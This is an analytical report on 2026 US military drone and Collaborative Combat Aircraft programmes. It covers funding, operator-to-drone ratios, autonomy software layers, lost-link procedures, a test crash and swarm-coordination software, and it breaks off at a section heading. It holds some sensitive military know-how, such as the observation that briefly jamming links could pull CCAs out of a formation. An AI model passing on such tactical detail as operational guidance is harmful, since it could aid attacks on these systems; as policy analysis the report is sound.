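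The bills that followed support Collins's point. None of the congressional spending bills took account of the reconciliation money, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for DAWG, which is less than 2 per cent of the request but more than four times what it received in 2026.

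Even the regular budget was unfinished by 3 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House had passed its version of the annual defence authorisation act, which sets out what the Pentagon may spend money on, but Congress had enacted neither that act nor the appropriations act that supplies the money.

On 14 October, two weeks into the fiscal year, Hegseth told an Army conference that the Pentagon was still requesting roughly $50 billion through reconciliation to produce autonomous and robotic systems in far greater numbers. Oliverio treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but the department's overview shows that the $53.6 billion was also a reconciliation request, so Hegseth may have been rounding the same figure. The two figures therefore don't establish that the Pentagon wants more than $100 billion.

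CCAs are much less exposed because their funding is in the regular budget. The Air Force requested $2.58 billion to develop and buy them, and the three committees that had acted by the summer proposed between $2.44 billion and $2.58 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The request includes the $996.5 million to begin production, which would buy 33 aircraft at $30 million each if all of it went to aircraft.

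### How many people 340,000 drones need

The Pentagon chooses its small drones through contests called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the competing models. The first led to orders for about 30,000 drones. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that after the second, in September 2026, the department planned to buy about 60,000 more. Harper puts the programme's goal at more than 200,000 by 2027, below the Army's 340,000. Two more main contests are due, along with one for "bomber" drones. According to Oliverio, Hegseth expects hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions later.

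As with loitering munitions, staffing depends on how many of these drones are in the air at once, which follows from how often soldiers launch them and how long each one flies:

Drones in the air = launches per hour × hours per flight

Operators on duty = drones in the air / control ratio

If the Army used all 340,000 drones at a steady rate over a year, and each flight took half an hour, it would launch about 39 an hour and have 19 in the air on average.

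| How the Army uses the drones | In the air at once | Operators, one drone each | Operators, ten drones each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 340,000, evenly over a year | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| All 340,000, evenly over 30 days | 236 | 236 | 24 |
| 1,000 launched together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 launched together | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Keeping 19 people at the controls day and night takes about 80 operators working 40-hour weeks. Three million drones, used evenly over a year, would need about 171 operators on duty at any time. If soldiers launch their drones one after another, a stockpile in the millions is no reason to have each soldier control more than one at a time.

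This calculation understates the need for operators because fighting comes in bursts and soldiers are spread over a wide area. A company under attack needs its own operators at that moment, even if they were idle the day before. The Army has to train enough people for the busiest hours in every place it might fight. That could mean thousands of operators, but each could still fly one drone at a time.

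Launching 10,000 drones at once, less than 3 per cent of the planned 340,000, would take 10,000 trained people if each drone had its own operator. With fewer operators, the commander would have to launch a smaller attack or have each operator control more than one drone.

One way to launch thousands of drones with few operators and little new software is to send them along preloaded routes to fixed targets. An operator might spend 15 seconds launching each drone and then leave it alone for its half-hour flight. By the fan-out formula, that operator could handle 121 drones (1,800 / 15 + 1). But nobody would be watching most of them after launch, so whoever chose the targets and routes would have made nearly every decision in advance.

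The second Gauntlet had a category for close-quarters battle, where a soldier is likely to steer one drone at a time, and another for deep strike, where a commander might well want to launch many together. The published plan does not break down the 60,000 drones by category. Officials praised the drones in this contest for their range, lower price and closer ties to American suppliers, but did not mention how many one person could fly. For the small drones the Pentagon is buying now, launching one after another is probably a better guide to staffing than launching many together. The case for more drones per operator depends on mass attacks, which may be a small share of all flights but are a large part of why the Pentagon wants so many drones.

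Having each operator control more drones would also leave much of the work unchanged. If unpacking, arming and checking a drone takes ten minutes, preparing 10,000 takes about 1,667 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 208 people.

### When budgets hold the ratio down

A tight budget can also limit autonomy. Without the reconciliation money, the Pentagon loses most of what it hoped to spend on shared control software. It can still buy simple drones, since the small-drone programme was placing orders before Congress had acted on the 2027 budget. A force with many simple drones and little software to coordinate them would mostly need one operator per drone.

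The low price of small drones has a similar effect. A computer and sensors costing $1,000 would add about a third to the price of a $2,900 drone, and the drone destroys them on its first successful attack. A manufacturer competing partly on price has good reason to leave them out. Running the software elsewhere, such as on the operator's tablet, avoids losing this hardware but depends on a radio link that the enemy may jam.

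For CCAs, delay is the more likely constraint, because the first production order has to wait for the 2027 budget. A late budget could help if software work continued in the meantime, because pilots would have more time before the fleet arrives to learn how many aircraft they can direct. But a stopgap budget could slow the software work too.

The software contracts contain another restraint. *USAF Orders Both General Atomics' FQ-42 And Anduril's FQ-44 Into Production* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying it will pay the full licence fee only for a combat capability that matches what its operators need and report. This gives pilots some influence over what a company earns, which they could use to reject software that requires them to supervise too many aircraft or to reward software that lets them supervise more.

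Cuts to testing remove the evidence of what ratio is safe without lowering the ratio itself. Testing one pilot with four CCAs puts $120 million of uncrewed aircraft in the air, so a programme short of money might well settle for simulations or fewer aircraft. The Air Force would then have to choose a ratio without knowing how pilots cope with four real CCAs.

Budget cuts limit the number of drones per operator most reliably when they come before the Pentagon has bought the drones. A unit that already has hundreds in storage will still have them after its software and training money is cut. In peacetime it can fly a few at a time with the operators it has, but in a war its commander will be under pressure to launch as many as possible and may give each operator more drones than anyone has tested.

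## The software on board Collaborative Combat Aircraft

A fighter pilot can supervise several CCAs only if software does the flying and much of the planning. The Air Force has published how it divides this work between two layers, flight autonomy and mission autonomy. It has not published the rules the software follows in a fight, so outsiders must infer some of what happens between a pilot's order and the aircraft's action.

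### From the pilot's tap to the attack

An F-22 pilot might tap a tablet to send one CCA to patrol an area 40 kilometres ahead and look for enemy fighters. The pilot decides which aircraft goes, where it goes and what it does there. F-22 pilots have given orders like this to a stand-in drone, and Singsit (2026) reports in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* that one of them had "airborne tactical control" of a real CCA in October 2026. But a pilot can choose only from the orders on the tablet, which engineers and Air Force staff presumably settle long before the flight. If there is no order for "patrol, but stay away from that ship", the pilot has to draw a smaller patrol area instead.

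Mission autonomy turns the order into a plan. *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of U.S. Air Force briefing slides, assigns this layer "tactical and mission level functions". For a patrol, that probably means choosing the route, the height and when to switch on the radar. Public material describes this division of labour, but not which of these choices the pilot can see or overrule.

A Navy test gives some idea of how much a patrol order leaves to the software. NAVAIR (2026), the command that buys the Navy's aircraft, describes two BQM-177A target drones flying under Hivemind, Shield AI's mission software, which also flies CCAs. A simulated F/A-18 fighter ordered the drones to defend set patrol positions. When simulated enemy aircraft moved in, the drones responded "according to their mission tasking". The order apparently specified only where the drones should patrol and left the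 software to decide how to respond to each intruder.

Once mission autonomy has a plan, it commands manoeuvres, such as a turn to the east. Flight autonomy, which the aircraft's manufacturer supplies, works out how to move the control surfaces and set the engine. It can also change a commanded manoeuvre. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander, president of the General Atomics division that builds the YFQ-42, says the autopilot limits the commands it receives to protect the aircraft. If mission autonomy commands a turn that would overstress the wings, flight autonomy should fly a gentler one. Anduril's FQ-44 presumably has similar limits.

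The pilot takes no part in these exchanges and may be unable to steer the aircraft by hand if they go wrong. According to Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft From Concept to Combat Readiness*, Anduril deliberately avoided "putting a stick and throttle in a box" and treating its CCA as another remotely piloted aircraft. Without manual control, a pilot who dislikes what the mission software is doing would have to give that same software another order.

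On patrol, the CCA's radar detects other aircraft, and the software reports them to the pilot. The Air Force has said that the first CCAs are to pass sensor data to crewed fighters. It hasn't said how much of that data the software will filter out, or what level of confidence it will require before labelling a contact as an enemy. These settings matter because software that is usually right can still produce many false alarms. Suppose there are 44 aircraft in range, four of them enemies, and the software labels 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would correctly label about four enemies, but it would also label two of the other 40 aircraft as enemies, so about a third of the "enemy" symbols on the pilot's screen would be wrong.

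For the final step, the attack, the Air Force says it plans for the pilot to select the target and the CCA to fire its own missile. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) quotes DARPA's description of a similar division in its air combat research. A person may set the overall strategy, choose and rank the targets and pick the weapon, while software handles the details of manoeuvre and "engagement tactics". The word "may" leaves room for software to do more, and DARPA's description of its research does not bind the Air Force. The CCA will probably suggest targets, since it has the closest view of them, and choose its own firing position after the pilot approves, but neither point is public.

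The Air Force also asked its Scientific Advisory Board how to divide work between the pilot and artificial intelligence. According to its public abstract, the board's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Next Generation Air Dominance* (2023) examined "alternative allocations" of functions between the two, the technical risks, and ways of testing whether CCAs perform as intended. The abstract shows that the Air Force was considering more than one division of labour before it chose its aircraft, but it omits the board's recommendations, which readers have to request from a Pentagon office.

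### Software sold separately

The two layers can come from different companies because the government owns the standard that connects them, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). A consortium developed it, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. It works somewhat like the standard that lets one app run on phones from several manufacturers. An aircraft maker builds flight software that accepts requests in the standard form, and a mission-software company writes a program that sends them. The aircraft maker then installs that program and makes sure the whole system works.

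The Air Force calls this "software sold separately". It wants to be able to replace a disappointing software supplier without replacing the aircraft, and to change tactics quickly, which it can do because the mission software is separate from the code that keeps the aircraft in the air. Its announcement of the standard's publication, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, promises rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". But airworthiness only covers whether an aircraft can fly safely, so an update could preserve it and still send the aircraft too close to an enemy missile battery.

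Flight tests of the standard on CCAs began in February 2026 with RTX Collins' mission software, Sidekick, which flew on General Atomics' YFQ-42 and took orders from an operator on the ground. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* announced on 12 February that Shield AI had also started flight testing its mission software with Anduril's YFQ-44, but Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) reported that Shield AI and Anduril had not yet flown together.

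Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* describes a 24 February flight in which a YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed a series of test tasks. The aircraft then switched in flight to Anduril's own mission software, Lattice, which repeated the tasks. The software companies and the Air Force often call such programs "AI pilots".

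These flights showed that a CCA can run mission software from a company that didn't build it, and that the software can be changed without rebuilding the aircraft. They did not show that any program can fly any CCA. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official page for the standard, says Sidekick and Hivemind have flown on both companies' prototypes. But in the article it summarises, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Ben Bradley of Shield AI said Hivemind had flown General Atomics' CCA only in simulation. The real General Atomics jet Hivemind had flown was the older MQ-20.

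Estimates of how long a swap takes vary because people are timing different jobs. Open Arsenal gives "hours rather than months" for moving software between aircraft, while Bradley said that adapting Hivemind to a new type takes weeks. An Air Force colonel told Taylor (2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*) that the time needed to replace the user interface had been cut from four months to less than five hours, but that was in a laboratory. Weeks is the more realistic figure for a new combination of aircraft and software. Once that work is done, switching can be almost immediate, as it was in February.

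Easy replacement also makes any control ratio less permanent. Lieutenant Colonel Jensen, whose unit experiments with CCAs, said that the competing programs differ and that some are better than others. If pilots can leave one program alone for 90 seconds and another for only 45, a ratio that is safe with the first may be unsafe with the second. Updates can cause the same problem. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that Jensen wants pilots to fly, criticise the software and return the next day to an improved version. That is a good way to fix faults, but a pilot who has spent a month learning how the aircraft behaves may find some of that knowledge out of date.

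### Six companies, three of them funded first

News reports differ on how many companies are competing to supply the mission software. The subheadline of *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) mentions "six other companies" besides the two aircraft makers. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* mentions three others.

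The Air Force's own announcement of 17 June 2026 settles the matter. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six companies in all: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Two of the six are the aircraft makers, so there are four others. The Air Force gave money for the first six months of competition to Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI, which is probably where Aviation Week's three came from. A second six-month round follows, and then the choice of a primary supplier, due by summer 2027. (An older figure of five refers to companies that had earlier contracts to develop the software.)

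Anduril became one of the three soon after February, when the Air Force was not considering its Lattice software for the first batch of CCAs. Anduril appears to have developed Lattice with its own money. If Lattice wins, Anduril will supply both layers of software on its own FQ-44, and its mission software will also fly the rival FQ-42. The Air Force would still have an alternative, because it can buy licences from any of the six companies at any time over six years.

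### Are simple algorithms enough?

General Kunkel's claim that simple algorithms had proved sufficient depends on what a CCA has to handle alone between the pilot's checks. In the earlier example of a pilot who also has to fly and fight, a CCA needs 30 seconds of neglect time for every other CCA the pilot supervises. The last column of the table uses a round figure of 1,000 metres a second for the missile's average speed.

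| CCAs per pilot | Neglect time needed | How far a missile flies in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 seconds | 30 km |
| 4 | 90 seconds | 90 km |
| 8 | 210 seconds | 210 km |

A missile fired at a CCA from 40 kilometres away takes 40 seconds to arrive. A pilot with two CCAs will check the threatened one at least once in that time, though perhaps too late to help. If the pilot has eight, a missile fired from 200 kilometres away could hit the CCA between two checks. At high ratios of CCAs to pilots, the aircraft therefore has to detect and dodge missiles by itself. Software also has to prevent collisions, even if the pilot supervises only one CCA, because two jets 500 metres apart and closing at 50 metres a second will collide in ten seconds.

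Simple software can do some of this. A rule such as "if a missile is coming, turn away and dive" takes little computing and works just as well after 210 seconds of neglect as after 30. But simple rules don't cover every situation. Turning away might take the CCA across another aircraft's path, or leave a gap that lets the enemy reach the fighter. A CCA with simple rules could therefore have a neglect time of half an hour on a quiet patrol and almost none in a confusing fight.

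Another advantage of simple rules is that pilots can learn to predict them. Lieutenant General Cropsey told the February conference that people need to be able to "intuitively assess the inputs and the outputs" of the software. This is harder with programs that learn their own tactics. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which Moscioni describes, the most advanced programs trained by fighting simulated battles against themselves, and one decisively beat a skilled human pilot in a simulated dogfight. Even a winning program's choices can be hard to explain, and a pilot who cannot tell why a CCA turned left will probably check on it more often.

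To narrow this gap, Jensen wants to use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to ask after each flight what the aircraft did at a certain moment and why. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing a mission-review tool that lets pilots "quickly query and assess" how a mission went, according to the laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE*. Language models can give fluent explanations that are wrong, so pilots would have to compare the answers with the recorded data. If the software used simple rules, that data could show directly which rule the aircraft followed.

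The flight tests so far give Kunkel's claim only limited support. A year after he made it, Jensen was treating the CCA software like a student pilot, checking that it could stay in its assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI now routinely flies close-range mock dogfights and that combat beyond visual range is the next step. The November flights that Stassis reported were partial progress toward that step, with Hivemind using long-range tactics with several CCAs in formation. They show that the software can carry out these tactics, but not how long a pilot could safely ignore it during them.

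In an earlier test, in July 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A drones. The F-16C is the more useful example, because the F-15E carries a second crew member who can share the work. On the assumptions above, controlling two drones requires a neglect time of only about 30 seconds. Simple algorithms are probably enough for that, and for larger numbers of CCAs that hold a position and carry missiles for the pilot to fire. No public evidence shows that they are enough for one pilot to control eight CCAs in a fight.

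### When the link is lost

A CCA loses link when jamming, a broken radio or a mountain cuts it off from its human controller. Ordinary drones then follow preloaded instructions. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* explains that they do so until contact returns or they can end the flight safely. Manufacturers and operators have used different procedures, which makes it harder for air traffic controllers to predict what a drone will do.

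The Air Force has not published the instructions for CCAs. In principle, a CCA could do any of the following.

| Instruction | When it works well | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the last task | The interruption is short | The situation has changed and the task no longer makes sense |
| Circle at an agreed point | Contact is likely to return there | The aircraft burns fuel and is easy to find |
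| Fly home | Contact is unlikely to return | The fighters lose its missiles, and friendly forces may mistake it for an enemy |
| Look for another controller | Other friendly aircraft are nearby | The new controller does not know what it was doing |

The software company probably decides which responses to a lost link are possible, senior commanders decide which are acceptable, and mission planners pick one for a particular flight. At Edwards in April, operators loaded the mission plan from a laptop before take-off, and that plan would naturally include lost-link instructions. If the enemy then jams the link, the pilot still has formal authority over the CCA, but the aircraft's behavior depends on the people who wrote the instructions and on how the software interprets them.

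How long a CCA waits before treating its link as lost has tactical consequences. If it flies home after ten seconds without a signal, an enemy could remove every CCA from a formation by jamming their links for eleven seconds. If it waits five minutes, it flies another 81 kilometres at 270 metres a second on orders that may be out of date.

A long interruption also requires more of the software than a high control ratio does. If one pilot controls eight CCAs, each must operate alone for 210 seconds, but five minutes of jamming requires every CCA to do so for 300 seconds, even one that has its own pilot. The Air Force therefore needs aircraft that can operate alone for minutes at a time even if it settles on a ratio of one or two. Once it has them, part of the technical argument against higher ratios disappears. A person must still make some decisions, and all the aircraft may need those decisions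 at once after a period of jamming.

Shield AI says it has already solved much of this. In the company article *Beyond the Airframe*, Bradley (2026) writes that Hivemind "understands commander intent, adapts, and executes" when the data link is lost. He flew F-16s, so he knows the problem at first hand, but he is also selling the product and gives no test results. Understanding a commander's intent is a demanding claim. A person told to protect a tanker aircraft knows to follow it if it moves, whereas software that stores the order as a patrol area may keep guarding that area after the tanker has left.

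Merlin Labs is working on the part of A-GRA that deals with unexpected problems. FLYING's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that the aim is for aircraft to detect faults, recover from failures and adapt when the mission changes. This could eventually give different CCAs a common way to handle a lost link, although someone would still have to choose the instructions.

The most important unknown is whether a CCA may complete an attack that the pilot approved just before the link failed, which depends on weapons policy as well as software. It is also not publicly known whether a pilot can change the lost-link instructions in flight, for example when the planned meeting point turns out to be within range of an enemy missile battery.

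### Why a YFQ-42A crashed

A YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April 2026 near a company-owned airport in the California desert because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the company and the Air Force reviewed the accident jointly, and technical authorities approved the new software before flights resumed.

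The fault was in the autopilot, which is part of flight autonomy, the layer that handles basic flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* notes that the autopilot is separate from the mission software that Collins and Shield AI were developing. The crash is therefore not evidence that an "AI pilot" made a bad tactical decision.

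Alexander told Trimble that those basics were new because General Atomics' standard autopilot, which has about 9.3 million flight hours behind it, flies long-endurance drones such as the Reaper, which do not make violent manoeuvres. The YFQ-42 needed what he called a "fighter autopilot", which had made only about 43 flights. It uses a technique called inversion. The software starts with the desired motion and works backwards, through a mathematical model of the aircraft, to the control movements that should produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, those control movements will be wrong too. For instance, if the nose is heavier in the model than on the real aircraft, the autopilot will pull up too hard. General Atomics has not said whether this is what happened.

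Forty-three flights are also too few to reveal many faults. An autopilot that crashed the aircraft on one flight in 20 would have about a one in nine chance of completing all 43 without a crash. Ground tests and simulation can find some of the remaining faults, but they also use models of the aircraft, and both may miss a mistake in the model.

The immediate fault in the crash was in the software's calculation. Nobody has said publicly whether it began with a badly written equation, a faulty measurement or a number that someone entered wrongly, but the software repair makes a coding or design error the most likely explanation. Software and human causes are hard to separate here, because engineers would have written that code and managers decided that it was ready to fly. Alexander said, "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick."

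The Air Force defended the speed. Colonel Helfrich said the programme "was and is set up to learn" even from "failing forward". This is a reasonable policy for a test aircraft with nobody on board, because a fault found in a desert test does much less harm than the same fault found in a war. It works only if the tests find the faults before the Air Force installs the software across a whole fleet.

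### One fault in many aircraft

Aircraft with identical software may all make the same mistake if they meet the same conditions, whereas pilots of crewed fighters do not automatically repeat one another's mistakes. Open Arsenal describes the ability to send new tactics to "the entire unmanned fleet simultaneously" as an advantage of the standard. It is one, but it also means that a bad update could reach every CCA before anyone notices the problem.

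Suppose a pilot supervises eight CCAs, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, as with worn-out engine parts, there is about an 8 per cent chance of losing at least one aircraft, but almost no chance of losing all eight. Now suppose the cause is a shared software fault that appears in 1 per cent of missions and disables all eight. The average number of losses is the same, but on any mission the pilot loses either all the aircraft or none.

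A pilot can do much less about a shared fault. Such a fault violates the fan-out formula's assumption that machines need help at different times. If all eight CCAs misread the same radar signal, the pilot has eight problems at once and no working CCA to take over the task. An enemy would also have good reason to look for such a fault, because a decoy that fools one CCA would probably fool the rest.

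Having two models of aircraft gives some protection against software faults. While General Atomics was repairing the YFQ-42A's autopilot, Airmen kept flying Anduril's YFQ-44A, which has different flight software. But if the Air Force buys mission software for both models from one supplier, a fault in that software could affect the whole fleet. A mistake in the A-GRA standard could spread further, since every supplier has to follow it.

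The Air Force could try each update on a few aircraft first and keep the previous version ready. It could also divide a formation between two companies' programs, so that four of a pilot's eight CCAs would probably keep working if one program failed. The standard makes this fairly easy. But the pilot would then have to remember how two programs behave, and might no longer be able to supervise eight aircraft.

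## The software meant to run mixed groups of drones

The Air Force requires both CCA models to work with one software standard. Replicator's machines had less in common because the military services had nominated products from many companies, some already well into development. To let a few people run those machines as a group, the Pentagon needed software in addition to what each drone carried.

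### Why each drone's own software was not enough

A drone that can fly itself and carry out a task may still have no information about the machines around it. A drone boat might search a bay that another company's aerial drone has just checked, because the two can't share that information. A person can read a position off the aerial drone's screen and type it into the boat's, but nobody could keep doing that for twenty machines.

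The first obstacle is that drones from different companies send messages in different formats. Connecting ten types directly to one another takes 45 translation programs, one for each pair (10 × 9 / 2). If all ten translate into a common format, ten programs are enough, and an eleventh type adds only one more.

The drones' software also has to define terms in the same way. Suppose one company's drones label a boat hostile at 60 per cent confidence, and another's do so only at 90 per cent. A shared map would show strong and weak warnings with the same symbol, so the operator could not tell them apart.

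Dividing up the work among the drones is harder still. The Congressional Research Service defines swarming as uncrewed systems coordinating autonomously with one another to accomplish a mission, so a hundred drones following separate preloaded routes are not a swarm. The service expects swarming to require further advances in artificial intelligence, communications or both.

According to Hicks and Sherman, Replicator's leaders required anyone who proposed a new machine for the second group of purchases to find the money for it, but they exempted the shared software from that rule. The exemption made sense because the Navy has good reason to pay for a better boat, but much less reason to pay for software that lets the Army's drones work with it.

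### ORIENT and ACT

DIU asked companies for the shared software in July 2024 and chose seven of them on 20 November. The work consisted of two efforts: Opportunistic, Resilient and Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology (ORIENT) and Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT; C4ISRNET, 2024). ORIENT was to keep people and machines in contact, and ACT was to let the machines work together on a mission.

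ORIENT was about communications. Defense Daily reports that DIU wanted operators to redirect different types of drone in real time, mainly in naval operations in the Pacific. This had to work over short-range radio and longer links, even where contact was intermittent or an enemy was interfering with it. DIU also preferred systems that could join and leave the network automatically, which matters when drones keep arriving, running out of power and being shot down.

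If an enemy jams a drone boat's satellite link, a resilient network might instead send the operator's order through a nearby ship and then an aerial drone to the boat. Finding that route by hand could take the operator longer than giving the order.

ACT dealt with dividing work among the drones once they could communicate. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Picks Anduril, L3 for Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2024) describes ACT's purpose as automatically coordinating swarms of thousands of drones. The awards also covered the screens and controls that people would use, according to Mukherjee (2024).

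ExecutiveGov (2024) lists Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI and Viasat as the ORIENT companies, and Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero as the ACT companies. Breaking Defense (2024) counts 119 applicants for ORIENT, and Bloomberg counts 132 for ACT. C4ISRNET's total of 251 is the sum of these two figures, so it probably counts some companies twice.

Six days before the awards, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command published a release that described the goal of coordinating "hundreds or thousands of unmanned assets". ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024) carried a company statement in which Anduril promised to coordinate thousands of machines in places without communications or satellite navigation.

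The evidence was on a smaller scale. Washington Technology's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024) repeats Anduril's claim that its Lattice software had let one soldier manage "multiple uncrewed aircraft", which could mean as few as two, in an Army test called EDGE23. The soldier used them for the demanding task of finding, identifying and destroying an anti-aircraft missile site.

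The schedule was also tight. DIU awarded the software contracts about six months after the first Replicator machines reached the forces and nine months before the August 2025 deadline. The contracts were for prototypes, so in those nine months the companies had to build the software, connect it to machines from other manufacturers and test it at sea and in the air.

### From one order to many tasks

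A person gives an order to a group, and the software turns it into tasks for individual drones. The details differ between products, and companies publish few of them, but any such system has to perform roughly the same steps.

A person first states a goal. In an example from AI Spectrum India's description of a Pentagon contest for such software, a commander wants to scan a coastline, give priority to fast-moving craft, keep radio silence, avoid a certain zone and receive a report within minutes. Two parts of that order conflict, because a drone that keeps radio silence may have no way to report. The software can ask the commander which matters more, which takes some of the commander's time, or follow a rule that an engineer wrote earlier, which reduces the commander's effective authority.

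The software then breaks the goal into tasks and assigns them. With ten drones and ten tasks, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them, so nobody can compare them all by eye. Sending the nearest drone to each place can give a poor result even with two drones.

| | Time to reach the north end | Time to reach the south end |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Drone B | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |

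Drone A is nearest to the north end. If it goes there and drone B goes south, covering both ends takes 20 minutes. If they swap, it takes 10. But drone B would reach the north end three minutes later than drone A, which would be a mistake if the commander expects the enemy there. The best assignment therefore depends on what the software is set to minimise. The commander can specify that in the order, but will often leave the default setting in place.

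The third step is to re-plan when something goes wrong. Suppose twelve drones are searching 120 square kilometres, ten each, and the search should take 30 minutes. Halfway through, the enemy shoots down three. The nine survivors have to search the remaining 60 square kilometres instead of 45, which takes 20 minutes instead of 15, ignoring the time they spend flying to the new areas. The software can let the search finish five minutes late, leave 15 square kilometres unsearched, or have the drones fly faster and look less carefully.

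The software can also misinterpret losses. If three drones disappear over the same hill, there is probably an enemy weapon nearby. Software that treats the losses only as a gap in the search would send three more drones there. A person might avoid the hill, or might decide that finding the weapon was worth risking another drone.

Bad communications make re-planning harder. If jamming splits twelve drones into two groups of six, each group may register the other as lost, and both then search the whole area. In an attack, both groups might send a munition at the same vehicle and none at another. ACT therefore depended on ORIENT, because drones cannot divide work reliably if they have different records of which drones are still flying.

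Finally, the software combines the drones' reports into a summary for the operator, because sixty drones each reporting once a minute would produce a report every second. The summary might show that the search is 90 per cent complete, with three drones lost and two suspicious boats found. This is much easier to read than sixty video feeds, but the missing 10 per cent could be the area around the hill, which the commander most needs to know about.

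| Choice | One operator per drone | Group tasking |
|---|---|---|
| Where to search, and what to avoid | The commander | The commander |
| Which machine goes where | The operators, following a plan | Software |
| What to do about a lost machine | The operators, by talking to each other | Software, unless it asks |
| When a machine goes home to recharge | Its operator | A battery rule that someone set in advance |
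| Which sightings reach the commander | The operators | A reporting threshold in the software |

The commander can usually change one of these choices, but with dozens of machines, frequent changes would bring back the workload the software was supposed to remove. The commander still controls the mission's purpose and limits, and handles the rest only when the software or the summary flags it.

### Missing software and colliding boats

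In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different companies as they worked together, which is almost exactly what ACT was meant to do.

One team in DARPA's OFFSET trials had directed more than a hundred robots in 2021, so the problem was probably not that large groups were impossible to coordinate. But that team had years to make the robots work with its own control system. Replicator had to connect finished products from competing companies, each with its own code and reasons for not sharing it. That would have been slow even if every drone had worked perfectly alone.

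A naval test off California in July 2025 showed how software trouble on one uncrewed boat can become a problem for others. Reuters reported that one boat stalled unexpectedly and, while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another ran into its side, went over the deck and landed back in the water. Saronic built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other. In a separate Navy test a few weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat ended up in the water.

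Reuters obtained videos of the collision and spoke to a dozen people familiar with the Navy's effort to build a fleet of such boats, so there is little doubt that it happened. According to The Maritime Executive (2025), the footage shows that the moving boat approached at high speed, hit a wave, rode up over the front of the stationary one and appeared to continue on its course.

It is less clear why the second boat did not stop or turn. It may have failed to detect the stalled boat, received no warning about it, or reacted too late. An operator could have had very little time to help. At an illustrative speed of 30 knots, a boat covers 150 metres in about ten seconds, and the officials were busy with the stalled boat. Like CCAs, the boats need to be able to avoid collisions on their own, because an operator is most likely to be looking at another machine when something has gone wrong.

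According to the summary of the Reuters report, software caused accidents in the boat tests, and the Pentagon had paused an autonomy software contract with L3Harris. L3Harris was one of the three ACT companies, so the pause may have affected Replicator directly, although the Pentagon could have had more than one such contract with the company.

Two accidents are too few to give a failure rate, and finding faults is one purpose of a test. Their timing matters more, because the Navy was still having basic trouble with individual boats a few weeks before Replicator's deadline, while the plan called for software that could coordinate hundreds or thousands of machines.

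### Hicks and Sherman's defence

Hicks and Sherman describe Replicator much more favourably, mainly as a way to show that the Pentagon could buy new technology quickly. They argue that it made later drone programmes easier. They say more than 500 companies competed for its hardware and software work. About three-quarters of the 30 or so winners were outside the traditional defence industry, and for many it was their first Pentagon contract.

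They also cite praise from people with no obvious reason to flatter them. Hegseth, who serves a president of the other party, told Congress in 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands of machines. That December, Admiral Paparo, whose forces were using the machines in exercises, said the work had made even more progress in recent months.

This is good evidence that Replicator delivered useful machines and that the Pentagon wanted more of them, but weaker evidence that the software worked. Hegseth was asking Congress for money to buy thousands more drones, and he spoke about how many the forces would receive, not how well they worked together. Paparo may have seen the shared software working, but he did not say so publicly. Hicks and Sherman describe why the Pentagon wanted the software and how it paid for it, but give no test results for ORIENT or ACT. They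 also note that the Journal gave "delays" as one reason for moving Replicator to DAWG.

The two accounts are compatible, partly because Hicks's public goal counted only machines and never included how many of them one person could direct. A warehouse with 3,000 drones would help to meet it even if each drone needed its own operator, so officials could describe Replicator as on track while the software was behind.

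The best evidence on this dispute is probably secret. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation of Replicator in July 2024, and its 2025 evaluation is classified. The Congressional Research Service links that investigation to questions about whether the chosen machines had enough range for the Pacific and could handle its weather.

### The $100 million contest

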